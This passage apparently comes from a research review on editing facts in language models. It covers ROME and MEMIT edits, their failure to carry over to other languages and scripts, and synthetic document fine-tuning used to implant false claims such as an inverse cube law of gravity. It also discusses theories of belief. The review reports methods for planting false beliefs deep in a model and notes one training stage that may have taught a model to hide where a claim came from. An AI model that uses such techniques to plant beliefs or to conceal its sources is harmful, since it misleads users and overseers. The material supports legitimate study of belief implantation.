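The exact formulas behind locate-then-edit methods make it possible to calculate what an English edit does to a question in another language. For the Calgary edit and its German version, the calculation goes like this:

1. The English edit takes the key k₁ at "Canada" and changes the layer's output there by r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁.
2. The German question produces a different key, k₂, at "Kanada". The edit changes the output there by only αr₁, where α is the fraction from ROME's formula that measures how far an edit reaches: 1 at the edited key and close to 0 at an unrelated one.
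3. An edit made in German would have changed the output by r₂ = v₂ − Wk₂.
4. The gap between what the German question needs and what it gets is g = r₂ − αr₁.

Verma and colleagues then split r₂ into a part that points along r₁ and a part at right angles to it, r₂ = γr₁ + r₂⊥. This gives

‖g‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

The first term, the parallel mismatch, is an error in strength, where the edit pushes in a useful direction but too weakly or too strongly. The second, the orthogonal mismatch, is an error in direction.

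Suppose the layer's output had only two components, the English edit wrote r₁ = (10, 0), and a German edit would have written r₂ = (4, 9). With α = 0.2, the German question gets (2, 0), which leaves a gap of (2, 9). Here γ is 0.4, so the formula gives (0.4 − 0.2)² + 0.9² = 0.85, and the gap is √0.85 ≈ 0.92 times as long as r₁. Raising α to 0.4 would close the gap in the first component but not the second, because the English edit's second component is zero. The gap would still be 0.90 times as long as r₁. Raising α to 1 would lengthen the gap to (−6, 9), because the edit would overshoot in the first component.

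The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B with ROME resemble this example. For German, α peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 and was 0.21 at layer 20, the edited layer. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. The ratio of r₂⊥'s length to r₁'s was between 0.88 and 0.97 at layer 20 in all four languages, so most of the gap came from direction. This ratio was still between 0.77 and 0.80 after choosing the best of seven layers separately for each fact and language, with the other language's update already known.

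Verma and colleagues could predict little of the missing part from the English update. They tried to estimate r₂ from r₁ with a linear formula, a small neural network and the average of similar facts. At layer 20, the best method explained 3.6% of the variation in German and about 1% in Hindi and Urdu. Predictors that also used the question or the keys might do better.

Another problem is that MEMIT writes a batch of facts at once, so a question about one fact can activate the updates for others. These stray effects measured 4 to 5 times as large as the intended one for German and 8 to 20 times as large for Hindi and Urdu.

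The gap only modestly predicts what the model answers. For individual facts, its correlation with the advantage of an edit made in the test language was between 0.11 and 0.22. A large orthogonal part is also not very surprising, because this layer's output has 4,096 components and two unrelated vectors of that length are usually almost at right angles. ROME finds each value by a numerical search, which may produce different vectors that would work equally well. In Chinese the search also has a different target word, since the answer is written in Chinese characters. So the mismatch alone doesn't show that the model stores the fact separately in each language.

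### The same fact reworded, reversed and translated

As a control within English, Verma and colleagues took 21 facts that could be reversed and compared the update for the original English prompt with the update that each alternative version would need.

| Version of the fact | Orthogonal mismatch | Increase over the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.718 | – |
| English, reversed | 0.829 | 0.111 |
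| German | 0.826 | 0.108 |
| Urdu | 0.920 | 0.202 |
| Hindi | 0.941 | 0.223 |
| Chinese | 1.031 | 0.313 |

ROME edits often still work on paraphrases, even though a paraphrase needs an update that points mostly in a different direction, so a mismatch of 0.7 doesn't prevent an edit from working. The five increases over the paraphrase's mismatch are more informative. All are statistically significant despite the small sample, and the increase for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese together was 0.25.

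German and the reversed English version have practically the same mismatch, but English edits often carry over to German and almost never to the reversed question. Something other than the mismatch must explain this difference. The obvious candidate is α, since "Kanada" produces a key somewhat like the edited one, whereas a reversed question hardly activates a forward edit.

### Bringing the languages closer together

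If English and Hindi questions produced more similar keys, more of an English edit should reach the Hindi answer. Verma and colleagues tested this by training layers 16 to 25 on translated facts before making edits. The training made the model's internal vectors for the same subject in different languages more alike, and less like the vectors for other facts. The table shows English ROME edits to Llama-3.1-8B before and after this training.

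| Test language | α | Orthogonal mismatch | Passed | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 72.6% → 61.2% | 0.38 → 1.18 |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 49.6% → 50.2% | −0.02 → 0.00 |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 46.7% → 59.2% | −0.03 → 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 33.6% → 39.5% | −0.20 → −0.15 |

The realignment repaired most of the difference between the keys but barely changed the orthogonal mismatch. Verma and colleagues read the pass rates as mixed, with gains for Urdu and Chinese and a loss for German. But in German, the edits shifted the realigned model three times as far towards the new answers, even though fewer of them passed. More edits passed in Chinese, although the average edit still shifted the model slightly away from the new answer. The realignment probably changed which answers the model preferred before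 any edit, and this affected the pass rates.

On this reading, realignment helped German but barely helped the other three languages, even though α rose above 0.5 in all three. That supports the researchers' main conclusion that similar keys are not enough. Realignment may also have raised α too far. The ideal α equals γ, but after realignment α had risen to 0.62 for Hindi, while γ was only 0.26. With these averages, the formula gives a Hindi gap that grows from about 0.92 to 1.02 times the length of r₁.

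However, realignment lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 4 to 8 percentage points in every language. On Gemma-3-4B, it lowered ROME's pass rate in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer.

### Spelling and script

Llama-3.1-8B could learn claims taught directly in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, so weak command of those languages isn't the main reason that edits made in English failed to carry over to them. Verma and colleagues point to how much the languages differ from English in grammar and structure. But the three distant languages they tested also use different scripts from English, so the experiments can't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of script.

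Results from more languages suggest that spelling matters. Wu, Ding and colleagues (*Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, 2025) edited Llama-2-7b-chat in English and tested it in twelve languages, scoring each answer by its overlap with the correct one. One of the methods they compared, a constrained form of fine-tuning called FT-L, scored only 52.9 out of 100 even in English, so its scores can serve as a rough baseline for a model that has learned nothing.

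ROME scored 96.4 in English. It beat FT-L by 9 to 21 points in Czech, Dutch, French, German, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, but the two were within 2 points in Russian, Thai and Chinese. MEMIT's lead over FT-L was 12 to 25 points in the first eight languages and at most 5 in the other three. The first eight all use the Latin alphabet. The split matches script more closely than relatedness to English, since Turkish and Vietnamese are unrelated to English and Russian is distantly related.

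When two languages share an alphabet, a name like "Horacio Coppola" usually keeps its spelling, so a question in the second language can produce a similar key and the edited model can give exactly the answer it learned. Some of the apparent transfer to German or Turkish may therefore come only from this shared spelling. A stricter test would use names that change between languages with the same script, such as "Munich" and "München".

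Hindi and Urdu are a useful pair because they are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts. With ROME on Llama-3.1-8B, Hindi edits moved the Urdu answers on CounterFact by only 0.07, compared with 1.12 for Urdu edits. Urdu edits moved the Hindi answers by 0.08, compared with 0.73 for Hindi edits. With AlphaEdit, by contrast, Hindi edits moved the Urdu answers by 0.71, about as far as Urdu edits did (0.68), though Urdu edits moved the Hindi answers less than half as far as Hindi edits did. A change of script evidently hinders some edits but does not always prevent them from carrying over.

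Transfer can also depend on which language the edit is made in. On CounterFact, editing Gemma-3-4B in Chinese with ROME moved the Chinese answers by 0.98 and the English answers by 0.85. Editing it in English moved the Chinese answers by only 0.03. Llama-3.1-8B showed little transfer in either direction on zsRE. Tests that edit only in English would miss differences between the two directions.

### The same answer from separate records

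A model that gives Ottawa as Canada's capital in both English and Chinese may store that fact once for both languages or separately for each. Its training text probably stated the fact many times in both languages, so it could have learned the fact twice. An edit made in English might then change only the English record, and the model would still answer Ottawa when asked in Chinese.

According to Verma and colleagues, Maxim Ifergan and others found in 2025 that consistent answers across languages don't necessarily mean shared internal representations, and that edits transfer better between languages with the same script. Verma and colleagues also cite contrasting evidence from Constanza Fierro and others, who found in 2025 that representations of subjects and relations seem largely transferable between languages. Both findings can be true, because recall takes several steps and languages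 may share some of them.

Controlling a model's training text in each language is a more direct way to find out where its answers come from. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary facts. They continued training a small English model, with 572 million weights, on Persian text, some versions of which lacked particular facts. If a model then got such a fact right in Persian, it had presumably learned it from English.

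The test covered 500 facts, such as Einstein's death in Princeton. For each one, the model had to give the true sentence a higher probability than four false ones, averaged over five wordings. In the harder version, the wrong answers resembled the right one, so the model couldn't succeed just by linking a Persian name with an Iranian city. The English-only model's score of 26.0% in Persian is a better baseline than the 20% expected from guessing.

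| Persian text used in training | Persian accuracy, all facts | Facts answered correctly in English | Facts answered wrongly in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
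| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

In the fourth row, the strictest test of transfer, the model answered 39.9% of the facts it knew in English correctly in Persian, compared with 27.5% for the model that had never read Persian. If it guessed the facts that did not transfer at that lower rate, about 17% transferred. With the complete Persian text it got 59.7% right, so much of its apparent bilingual knowledge came from reading the same facts in Persian. The last row shows that losing text in general did not cause the difference.

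Removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer didn't stop the model from learning the facts. Oji and colleagues suspect that it pieced them together from neighbouring sentences. A test of whether an implanted claim carries over from one language to another would also have to rule out this kind of leak.

The strictest test may still underestimate transfer. Without any sentence about Einstein, the model was never trained on his name in Persian script and had to infer whom the question was about. The researchers tried to separate this problem from the transfer of the fact itself by restoring the names in sentences that revealed nothing relevant, but accuracy fell further. They suggest that the repeated neutral sentences gave the model a shallow, purely Persian representation of each name, or that repetitive text harmed the model. Neutral sentences also don't show that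 the Persian name refers to the same Einstein as in the English text.

A model taught a claim about the invented Velloria in English may fail a test in Persian because its training never included the name in Persian script. Someone testing the claim should first check that the model connects the two spellings, for example by asking in Persian about an unrelated fact that it learned about Velloria in English. An edit about Canada avoids this problem if the model has already learned the country's name in both languages.

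Transfer also depended on how often a subject's name appeared in the English text. In the strictest test, facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times transferred at close to the baseline rate. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million appearances, Persian accuracy on facts known in English was 46% to 51%. This explains why facts about Persian subjects transferred to Persian less well (25.0%) than facts about world-famous ones (41.5%). The typical Persian subject appeared only 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 times for the typical world-famous subject, so the model had little English knowledge of it to transfer.

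Synthetic documents mention a claim's subject far more often than a single edit does, so claims implanted by fine-tuning on them might carry over better to other languages. The Persian experiment can't confirm this, because its facts came from an enormous amount of ordinary text.

Larger models also transfer facts unevenly between languages. Oji and colleagues cite ECLeKTic, a 2025 test built from facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Even the strongest models of the time often failed to recall these facts in another language, and larger models recalled more facts overall but weren't much better at transferring them. Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language tend to cover rare or local subjects, so the test probably understates how well models transfer well-known facts.

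### Methods that improve transfer

The simplest remedy is to teach the claim in every language where it needs to hold. The Hindi, Urdu and Chinese edits to Llama-3.1-8B show that this can work one language at a time, but not whether several versions of the same edit can coexist in one model.

Wu and colleagues found that on Llama-2-7b-chat, ordinary training of a single layer on the new answer (FT-M) carried over to all eleven other languages better than ROME and MEMIT did. FT-M scored 100.0 in English, 70.2 in German and 56.9 in Chinese. In Chinese it scored only 5 points higher than FT-L, so this advantage, too, was smaller across scripts.

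X-KDE, the paper's own method, did much better. It first fine-tunes a model on examples that pair a new fact in one language with questions and answers in another, including questions that the new fact should not affect. A second round of training then rewards answers in the language of the question, because after the first round the model sometimes replied in the language of the edit or only transliterated a name. LTE, another method, also trains a model to use facts supplied with the question. The results below compare X-KDE with three other methods on zsRE questions, with edits in English.

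| Method | English, trained question | Chinese, trained question | Chinese, needs an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| IKE | 99.6 | 67.8 | 59.0 |
| LTE | 99.9 | 76.9 | 67.5 |
| X-KDE | 99.9 | 94.8 | 77.4 |

In the test with twelve languages, X-KDE averaged 90.2 and LTE averaged 79.4. X-KDE's largest gain over LTE was in Thai, where it scored 89.7 and LTE scored 62.0.

X-KDE keeps new facts in an external store and supplies them when needed. Its training teaches the model how to use a fact in another language, not the fact itself, so these results don't show that a claim implanted in the weights has spread to other languages. Some of the gain probably also comes from the model getting better at Chinese. After training, its score on a Chinese test of everyday reasoning rose from 4.7 to 45.1, while its score on the English version fell from 64.2 to 59.5.

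Weak command of a language therefore does matter in some models, though it explains little of what happened in Llama-3.1-8B and Baichuan2-7B. IKE scored 67.8 in Chinese on Llama-2-7b-chat but was almost always right on Baichuan2-7B, which was built for both languages. When an implanted claim fails in translation, a tester can look for the cause by putting the claim in the prompt in its original language and repeating the translated question. If the model still fails, the problem is its command of the language or the names, and the failure is little evidence about whether it holds the claim.

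## Do varied training documents make a claim hold more widely?

Most of the failures described so far concern claims that a model learned from one sentence or from rewordings of it. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead uses thousands of different documents, and claims implanted this way hold more widely. They affect tasks that never mention the claim and appear in other languages. The main exceptions are claims that contradict something the model had already learned very well.

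The best evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion weights. The claims came in four grades of plausibility, from events after the end of the model's training data to egregious falsehoods such as the inverse cube law of gravity. For each claim, the researchers started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. They then compared three methods:

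- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **AlphaEdit.** They split the description into single facts and edited these into the weights.
- **SDF.** A language model listed types of document, thought up ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. Llama then trained on 40,000 of these, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

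### Using a claim without being asked about it

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like a fact from original training. One part of it is generality, which they test in three ways. For example, a model might be trained on the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In a *downstream task*, the model does work where the claim matters, such as writing code for a smart oven. In a *causal implication* question, it answers a question about a consequence of the claim that doesn't mention the claim itself, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery should have. In a *Fermi estimate*, it roughly calculates something the claim would change, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature.

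Older tests cover consequences closer to the edited fact. RippleEdits tests simple logical implications of an edit, and MQuAKE contains questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts, at least one of which has been edited.

Models usually acted on the claim in downstream tasks after either prompting or SDF, unless the claim was egregious. Both methods also affected answers to the two less direct kinds of question. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a claim but failed to make the model use the whole claim in related tasks. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact did not consistently improve the results.

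Slocum and colleagues measured each claim's plausibility as the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer in a two-option question. On most tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in SDF's success between claims.

Some of their example answers show how hard generality is to judge. One implanted claim held that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. A test question asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model and the prompted model both cited the invented research, but the SDF model estimated $66 million and the prompted model $23 million. The prompted model's figure was close to the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which did not use the claim. The SDF model's estimate was higher largely because of a guess of 68 students per programme, compared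 with 20 and 25 in the other two answers. These are single answers, and another run might give different numbers. Still, a model can mention a claim without the claim changing its conclusion, and a judge that looks for agreement with the claim may miss the difference.

The scoring has a more serious weakness. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers it found ambiguous. The reported rate is therefore

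F / (F + T)

where F counts the answers that fit the false claim and T those that fit the truth. Suppose that one model gives 90 answers that assume 450°F and 10 that assume 350°F. Another gives 45 that assume 450°F, 5 that assume 350°F, and 50 ambiguous ones. Both score 90%, though the second model clearly followed the claim in only 45% of its answers.

It makes sense to leave out an answer that has no bearing on the claim, such as a recipe for an unbaked cake. But the judge also counts an answer as "ambiguous" if it has substantial elements of both the false claim and the truth, according to the definition printed by Sutradhar and Roger, who reused the judge's instructions. A recipe that gives 450°F in one step and 350°F in another would therefore be left out of the score, although it is the kind of answer to expect from a model that holds the claim only partly.

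### What the documents have to contain

Slocum and colleagues tested whether variety mattered by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. These paraphrases were enough to make the model state the claim when asked about it directly, and more variety made little difference to those answers. However, more variety greatly improved the results on the generality tests.

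This fits the earlier finding that rewording a passage can leave its facts tied to the text around them. Slocum and colleagues attribute their result to varied documents forcing the model to connect the claim with its other knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that some of the 40,000 varied documents about hot ovens may well discuss bakery safety or maintenance costs, so the model could answer the test questions without inferring any consequences itself. Removing every document on the tested topics before training would show how widely the claim still generalizes.

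The content of the documents mattered more than their realism. The researchers started with poor documents, which contradicted the description in places, supported the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each improved the results substantially, while making the documents look more realistic helped much less. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference.

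Models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set worked about as well as training on 40,000 different documents for the same number of steps. But for one egregious claim, cutting the set to 2,000 documents lowered the share of false answers to open questions from 80% to 50%. Variety seems to matter more when the claim conflicts with a strong belief the model already has.

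A model can also bring up an implanted claim when it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, and a model trained without web pages mixed into its data could bring up Relyvrio when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Such a model would do well on tests of generality partly because it mentions the claim even when it isn't relevant. Mixing in web pages reduced the problem, as did starting each synthetic document with a fixed label that the model did not have to predict, which taught it to link the topic with the label. The final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the unedited model.

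Sutradhar and Roger found a different side effect in 25 models based on Qwen3-8B, each trained by SDF on one false claim. When asked whether invented things such as the mineral "orrenite" were real, the models gave "real" an average probability of 34.3%, up from 0.8% before training. They remained as confident as before about things that do exist.

### A law of gravity that holds in one kind of task

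Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance between two bodies leaves a quarter of the force. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant a false inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance would leave an eighth. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that presented the inverse cube law as true and asked what was false in it, the model picked out the law.

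The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the task. A physics problem needs a law to calculate with, and the training documents supplied one. A request for criticism implies that the text contains an error, which may prompt the model to compare the law with what else it knows about gravity. The model could evidently still recall Newton's law. This is a kind of reversion to the old answer, as in the editing experiments, but the trigger here is the question's purpose rather than its wording or direction.

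The pattern extended beyond gravity. In another experiment, models first answered an open question in line with the implanted claim, then had to criticise that answer and answer again. This made them give up many egregious claims but had less effect on plausible ones. Telling models that a different model had written the first answer sometimes helped them find the error. Models also did poorly on egregious claims when they saw full descriptions of both the true and the false world and had to choose between them.

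The gravity case would be clearer with a control in which the model is told to find an error in a correct text about Newton's law. A model given that instruction might object to whatever law the text is about. If it also marked Newton's law as false, its answer to the first text would be weak evidence of what it believes. Whether the original pattern counts as an in-between belief depends on how one defines belief.

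More plausible claims survived much stronger pressure. Kansas voters rejected an amendment on abortion in 2022, but a model trained to believe that it passed still said so, even after a warning that its recent training contained something false. On most such claims, SDF models also held their position through a four-turn debate, while prompted models often gave way. Letting Qwen3-32B reason in writing for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on its SDF claims. Plausible falsehoods were also harder to distinguish from true statements inside the model. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained simple classifiers on its internal states. The classifiers could separate most of the falsehoods from true statements, but not those about events after its training data ended, nor three of the five about earlier events.

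### One model for any claim

SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that accepts any claim written in a marked field of its prompt. In each training example, the field held a false claim, followed by a document that treated the claim as true. The model learned to predict only the document. At test time, the field held a claim the model had never seen. The training changes how the model treats claims in its prompt, but the test claim never enters the weights, so it is not implanted in the usual sense.

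An answer counted as belief only if it followed the claim without naming the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, Sutradhar and Roger report a belief rate of 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The number of claims mattered more than the number of documents about each. In a separate run with 40 claims, increasing the documents per claim from one to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32. Similarly, practice with request forms on some facts changed how a model could use others.

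Part of the rise from 0.09 to 0.65 may come from counting different kinds of answers. In an appendix, the share of answers that follow the claim without citing the prompt is about 0.54 after 100 claims, so the 0.65 probably includes answers that do cite it. The 0.09 seems to exclude them, because in the run with 40 claims the original model followed the claim in 30% of answers but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. Excluding answers that cite the prompt from both figures would still show a large increase, from about 0.09 to about 0.54.

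The single model did nearly as well on causal implications and Fermi estimates as models trained by SDF on one claim each, except on claims about events after the training data. It cited the prompt more often in downstream tasks and backed down more easily when a user contradicted it.

Sutradhar and Roger have several doubts about what the belief rate measures. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On 50 claims from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits, the models followed claims without citing the prompt less often, though the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000. How often the models acted on a claim also depended on its framing. In a further stage of training, the researchers rewarded the model for following the claim without mentioning the prompt, which they note may have taught it to hide its source without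 strengthening its belief in the claim. The larger Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of the claims, but no more than 20% without citing the prompt, so they conclude that it was mostly obeying the field.

The test questions may add to the problem. One asks how many years passed between two events "based on this account", which encourages the model to go along with whatever is in the prompt. The model refers to "the given account" in its reasoning, but the judge still accepted the answer as belief without citation.

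Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal states with a Jacobian lens, which translates a state into the words it points towards. They counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after a false claim in the field, the count averaged 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the trained model. But with false statements from another dataset, the trained models' count was also close to zero inside the field, and about 0.3 when the same statements appeared elsewhere in the prompt. The field itself may therefore suppress signs of disbelief, whatever it contains.

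### Training on stories and reasoning

A claim can be easy to recall and still be useless as a step towards another answer. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that models should practise such steps during training. For a new fact such as "The CEO of McDonald's is Robert Sterling", their method works like this:

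1. Another language model writes a short background story around the fact.
2. The model to be edited lists related facts that it already knows and combines them with the new one in questions such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
3. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its prompt. A second copy, the student, usually sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

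If c is the story, q the question and r the response, training minimises

D_KL( p_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ p_student(r | q) )

where D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they are the same, which would mean that the student answers without the story exactly as the teacher does with it.

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on false claims from MQuAKE, such as the claim that Japan's official language is Swedish. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly from its original knowledge. The multi-step questions required one to four edited facts. The table shows accuracy when the model answered immediately and when it first reasoned in writing.

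| Training | Reworded, at once | Multi-step, at once | Reworded, after reasoning | Multi-step, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 52.5% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 7.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.0% | 17.6% | 28.3% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 23.7% | 98.1% | 27.1% |
| Stories and direct questions, answers only | 99.3% | 36.0% | 74.5% | 41.8% |
| Stories and direct questions, with reasoning | – | – | 98.7% | 60.8% |
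| Stories and multi-step questions, answers only | 96.6% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 43.6% |
| Stories and multi-step questions, with reasoning | – | – | 96.7% | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning on direct questions produced perfect scores on reworded questions, but the model could seldom use the facts in a longer chain. When the model answered multi-step questions without reasoning first, nearly all of the improvement came from training on multi-step questions, since training on stories and direct questions reached only 36.0%. The test questions had the same general structure as the training questions, but when the model reasoned before answering, rewriting them into unfamiliar forms hardly changed the results (82.8%). Some training questions may still have combined the same facts as the test questions.

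Written reasoning could also bring back the old answer. One edited model recalled the implanted claim that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, called it "fictional" in its reasoning, and reverted to its original answer. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers prevented most of these failures. In the SDF experiments on Qwen3-32B, by contrast, at most 10% of responses changed which claim they supported while reasoning. The experiments used different kinds of claims, though, and randomly chosen spouses may be less believable than carefully written narratives.

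The results differed for plausible updates about fictional people, such as a new CEO, where training on answers alone worked better than training on full reasoning. After answer-only training, the model correctly answered 99.0% of questions that combined two or three new facts when it reasoned first, compared with 37.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues suspect that full reasoning adds irrelevant steps that the student model copies.

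Stories also helped. Replacing them with bare facts lowered recall and multi-step accuracy, especially when the student learned from the teacher's reasoning. Without a story, the teacher sometimes wrote that it had to go along with the user's fact even though it conflicted with reality, and the student learned to treat the fact the same way. Slocum and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Llama on conversations that included an instruction to pretend a claim was true. The model stopped asserting the claim once they removed the instruction. Labelling the training documents as false, however, weakened only the egregious claims.

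Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, also train models to reason from edited facts, but they keep the facts in an external store and retrieve the closest match for each question. They report 89% accuracy on reworded questions with 20,000 to 30,000 facts. This score depends partly on retrieval, and it doesn't show that a claim stored in the weights would hold when a question is reworded.

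### Wording, direction, language and format

The four studies tested very different changes, and none tested reversal on its own.

| Study | Wording | Direction | Language | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | New questions | No | Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Korean | Open and two-option questions, practical tasks |
| Sutradhar and Roger | New questions | No | No | Questions and tasks; claim given as a sentence, article or policy document |
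| Gao and colleagues | Reworded questions | Only inside multi-step questions | No | Immediate answers and written reasoning |
| Fu and colleagues | Reworded questions | No | No | Claim given as a single fact or a passage |

Llama was trained only on English documents, but it agreed with the implanted claims as often as in English when Slocum and colleagues translated their open questions into the four other languages. Three of these use a different script from English, and the English edits in the previous section barely transferred to languages with other scripts. Varied documents may explain the difference, but Llama was also almost nine times as large as the edited model, and a judge assessed its whole answers, while the editing tests compared the probabilities of two names. Testing AlphaEdit and SDF on the same model, with the same translated questions and judge, would help separate these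 explanations.

Claims implanted by SDF also transfer across formats, from the documents the model trains on to the conversations in which it answers. Two-option questions gave similar results to open ones. However, none of these tests resembles the bare list entries that Pythia-410M failed on, such as "- Standard temperature for baking cakes:", which give the model far less context than a full question.

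Whether varied documents help a claim hold in reverse is harder to assess, because they are likely to state the fact in both orders. A correct reverse answer might show only that the training text contained it. The question about Robert Sterling's company has the same problem. To answer it, the model must go from his name to McDonald's, the reverse of the original fact, so the training itself provides practice in that direction. A clean test would use thousands of varied documents in which one name always comes before the other, then ask for the earlier name given the later one.

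## What do theories of belief say about partial patterns of answers?

Suppose a model with the Calgary edit names Calgary in English sentences but still answers "Ottawa" in German and after the list entry "- Capital of Canada:". Whether it believes that Calgary is the capital depends partly on what a belief is. Philosophers have long argued over people who sincerely say one thing but act as if another were true, or who remember a fact only when prompted. Their theories of belief differ on which facts about the model would matter.

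### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that a belief is just a collection of dispositions, which are tendencies to do something under certain conditions. Solubility, for example, is a disposition, and salt is soluble even when dry because it would dissolve in water. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) gives the example of someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge. This person tends to say so if asked, to look in the fridge when they want a beer, to feel surprise if they find none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house.

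Some of these dispositions are behavioural, such as dispositions to say or do certain things. Others are phenomenal, meaning they lead to conscious experiences such as surprise, or cognitive, meaning they lead to other mental states such as a new conclusion. Schwitzgebel calls the whole cluster associated with a belief its stereotype. A person can lack some of the dispositions and still have the belief, just as a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. The more of them a person has, and the more central those are to the stereotype, the better the description "believes" fits. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, including the disposition to state the belief.

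How close the match has to be depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but doesn't know whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can say she believes that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 if we want to predict her score in a quiz on dates, but we shouldn't say so if we want to know whether she will conclude that Europeans landed there, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases.

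A dispositionalist would therefore want to know much more about the Calgary model than how it answers in German. They would also ask whether it places the capital in Alberta, sends a visitor who wants to see the Canadian parliament to Calgary, and objects when a user mentions Ottawa as the capital. The description "gives the Calgary answer in English sentences" would fit both a model that does all of this in English and a model that does none of it.

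### Is poor German an excuse?

The dispositions that Schwitzgebel associates with a belief hold only if nothing interferes. In his example, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. Joe may deny having any because he doesn't want to share it, and he would keep quiet if speaking set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions, and neither response counts against Joe's belief. Joe's disposition to agree that there is beer in the fridge also depends on his hearing the question and understanding the language.

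If a model can't process German, its failure to give the implanted answer in German doesn't count against its believing the claim. But if it completes "Die Hauptstadt von Kanada ist" with "Ottawa", the old answer, it evidently processes German well enough that poor German can't explain the failure. If it gives an unrelated word instead, a tester can check whether it answers German questions about other capitals.

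Not knowing a name is a weaker excuse for inconsistent answers than not knowing a language. Schwitzgebel discusses Pierre, philosopher Saul Kripke's fictional character, who says in English that London is ugly but denies it in French because he doesn't know that "Londres" is London. Schwitzgebel treats this ignorance as a reason to hesitate over what Pierre believes. A model that learned about the invented country Velloria in English, and has never seen its name in Chinese characters, is in a similar position when asked about it in Chinese.

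An unfamiliar layout could be an excuse if the model doesn't recognise the request. A person who had never seen a list with blanks might not realise that "- Capital of Canada:" is a request for an answer. A tester can check this with "- Capital of Australia:". If the model answers "Canberra", it understands the layout and has no excuse for failing the Canadian entry. If it fails every such entry, the excuse is stronger, but the tester still has to work out whether the model didn't recognise the request or couldn't recall the answer. Failing to recall the answer isn't an excuse, because recalling a fact when asked is a central part of the stereotype.

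Excuses also need limits. Schwitzgebel points out in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that someone who excuses every counterexample can defend any claim about a person's dispositions. His rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the claim useless. For example, if we excuse Pythia-410M for failing on "For X, the capital is", the "belief" we attribute to it predicts little beyond its answers to the training phrasing.

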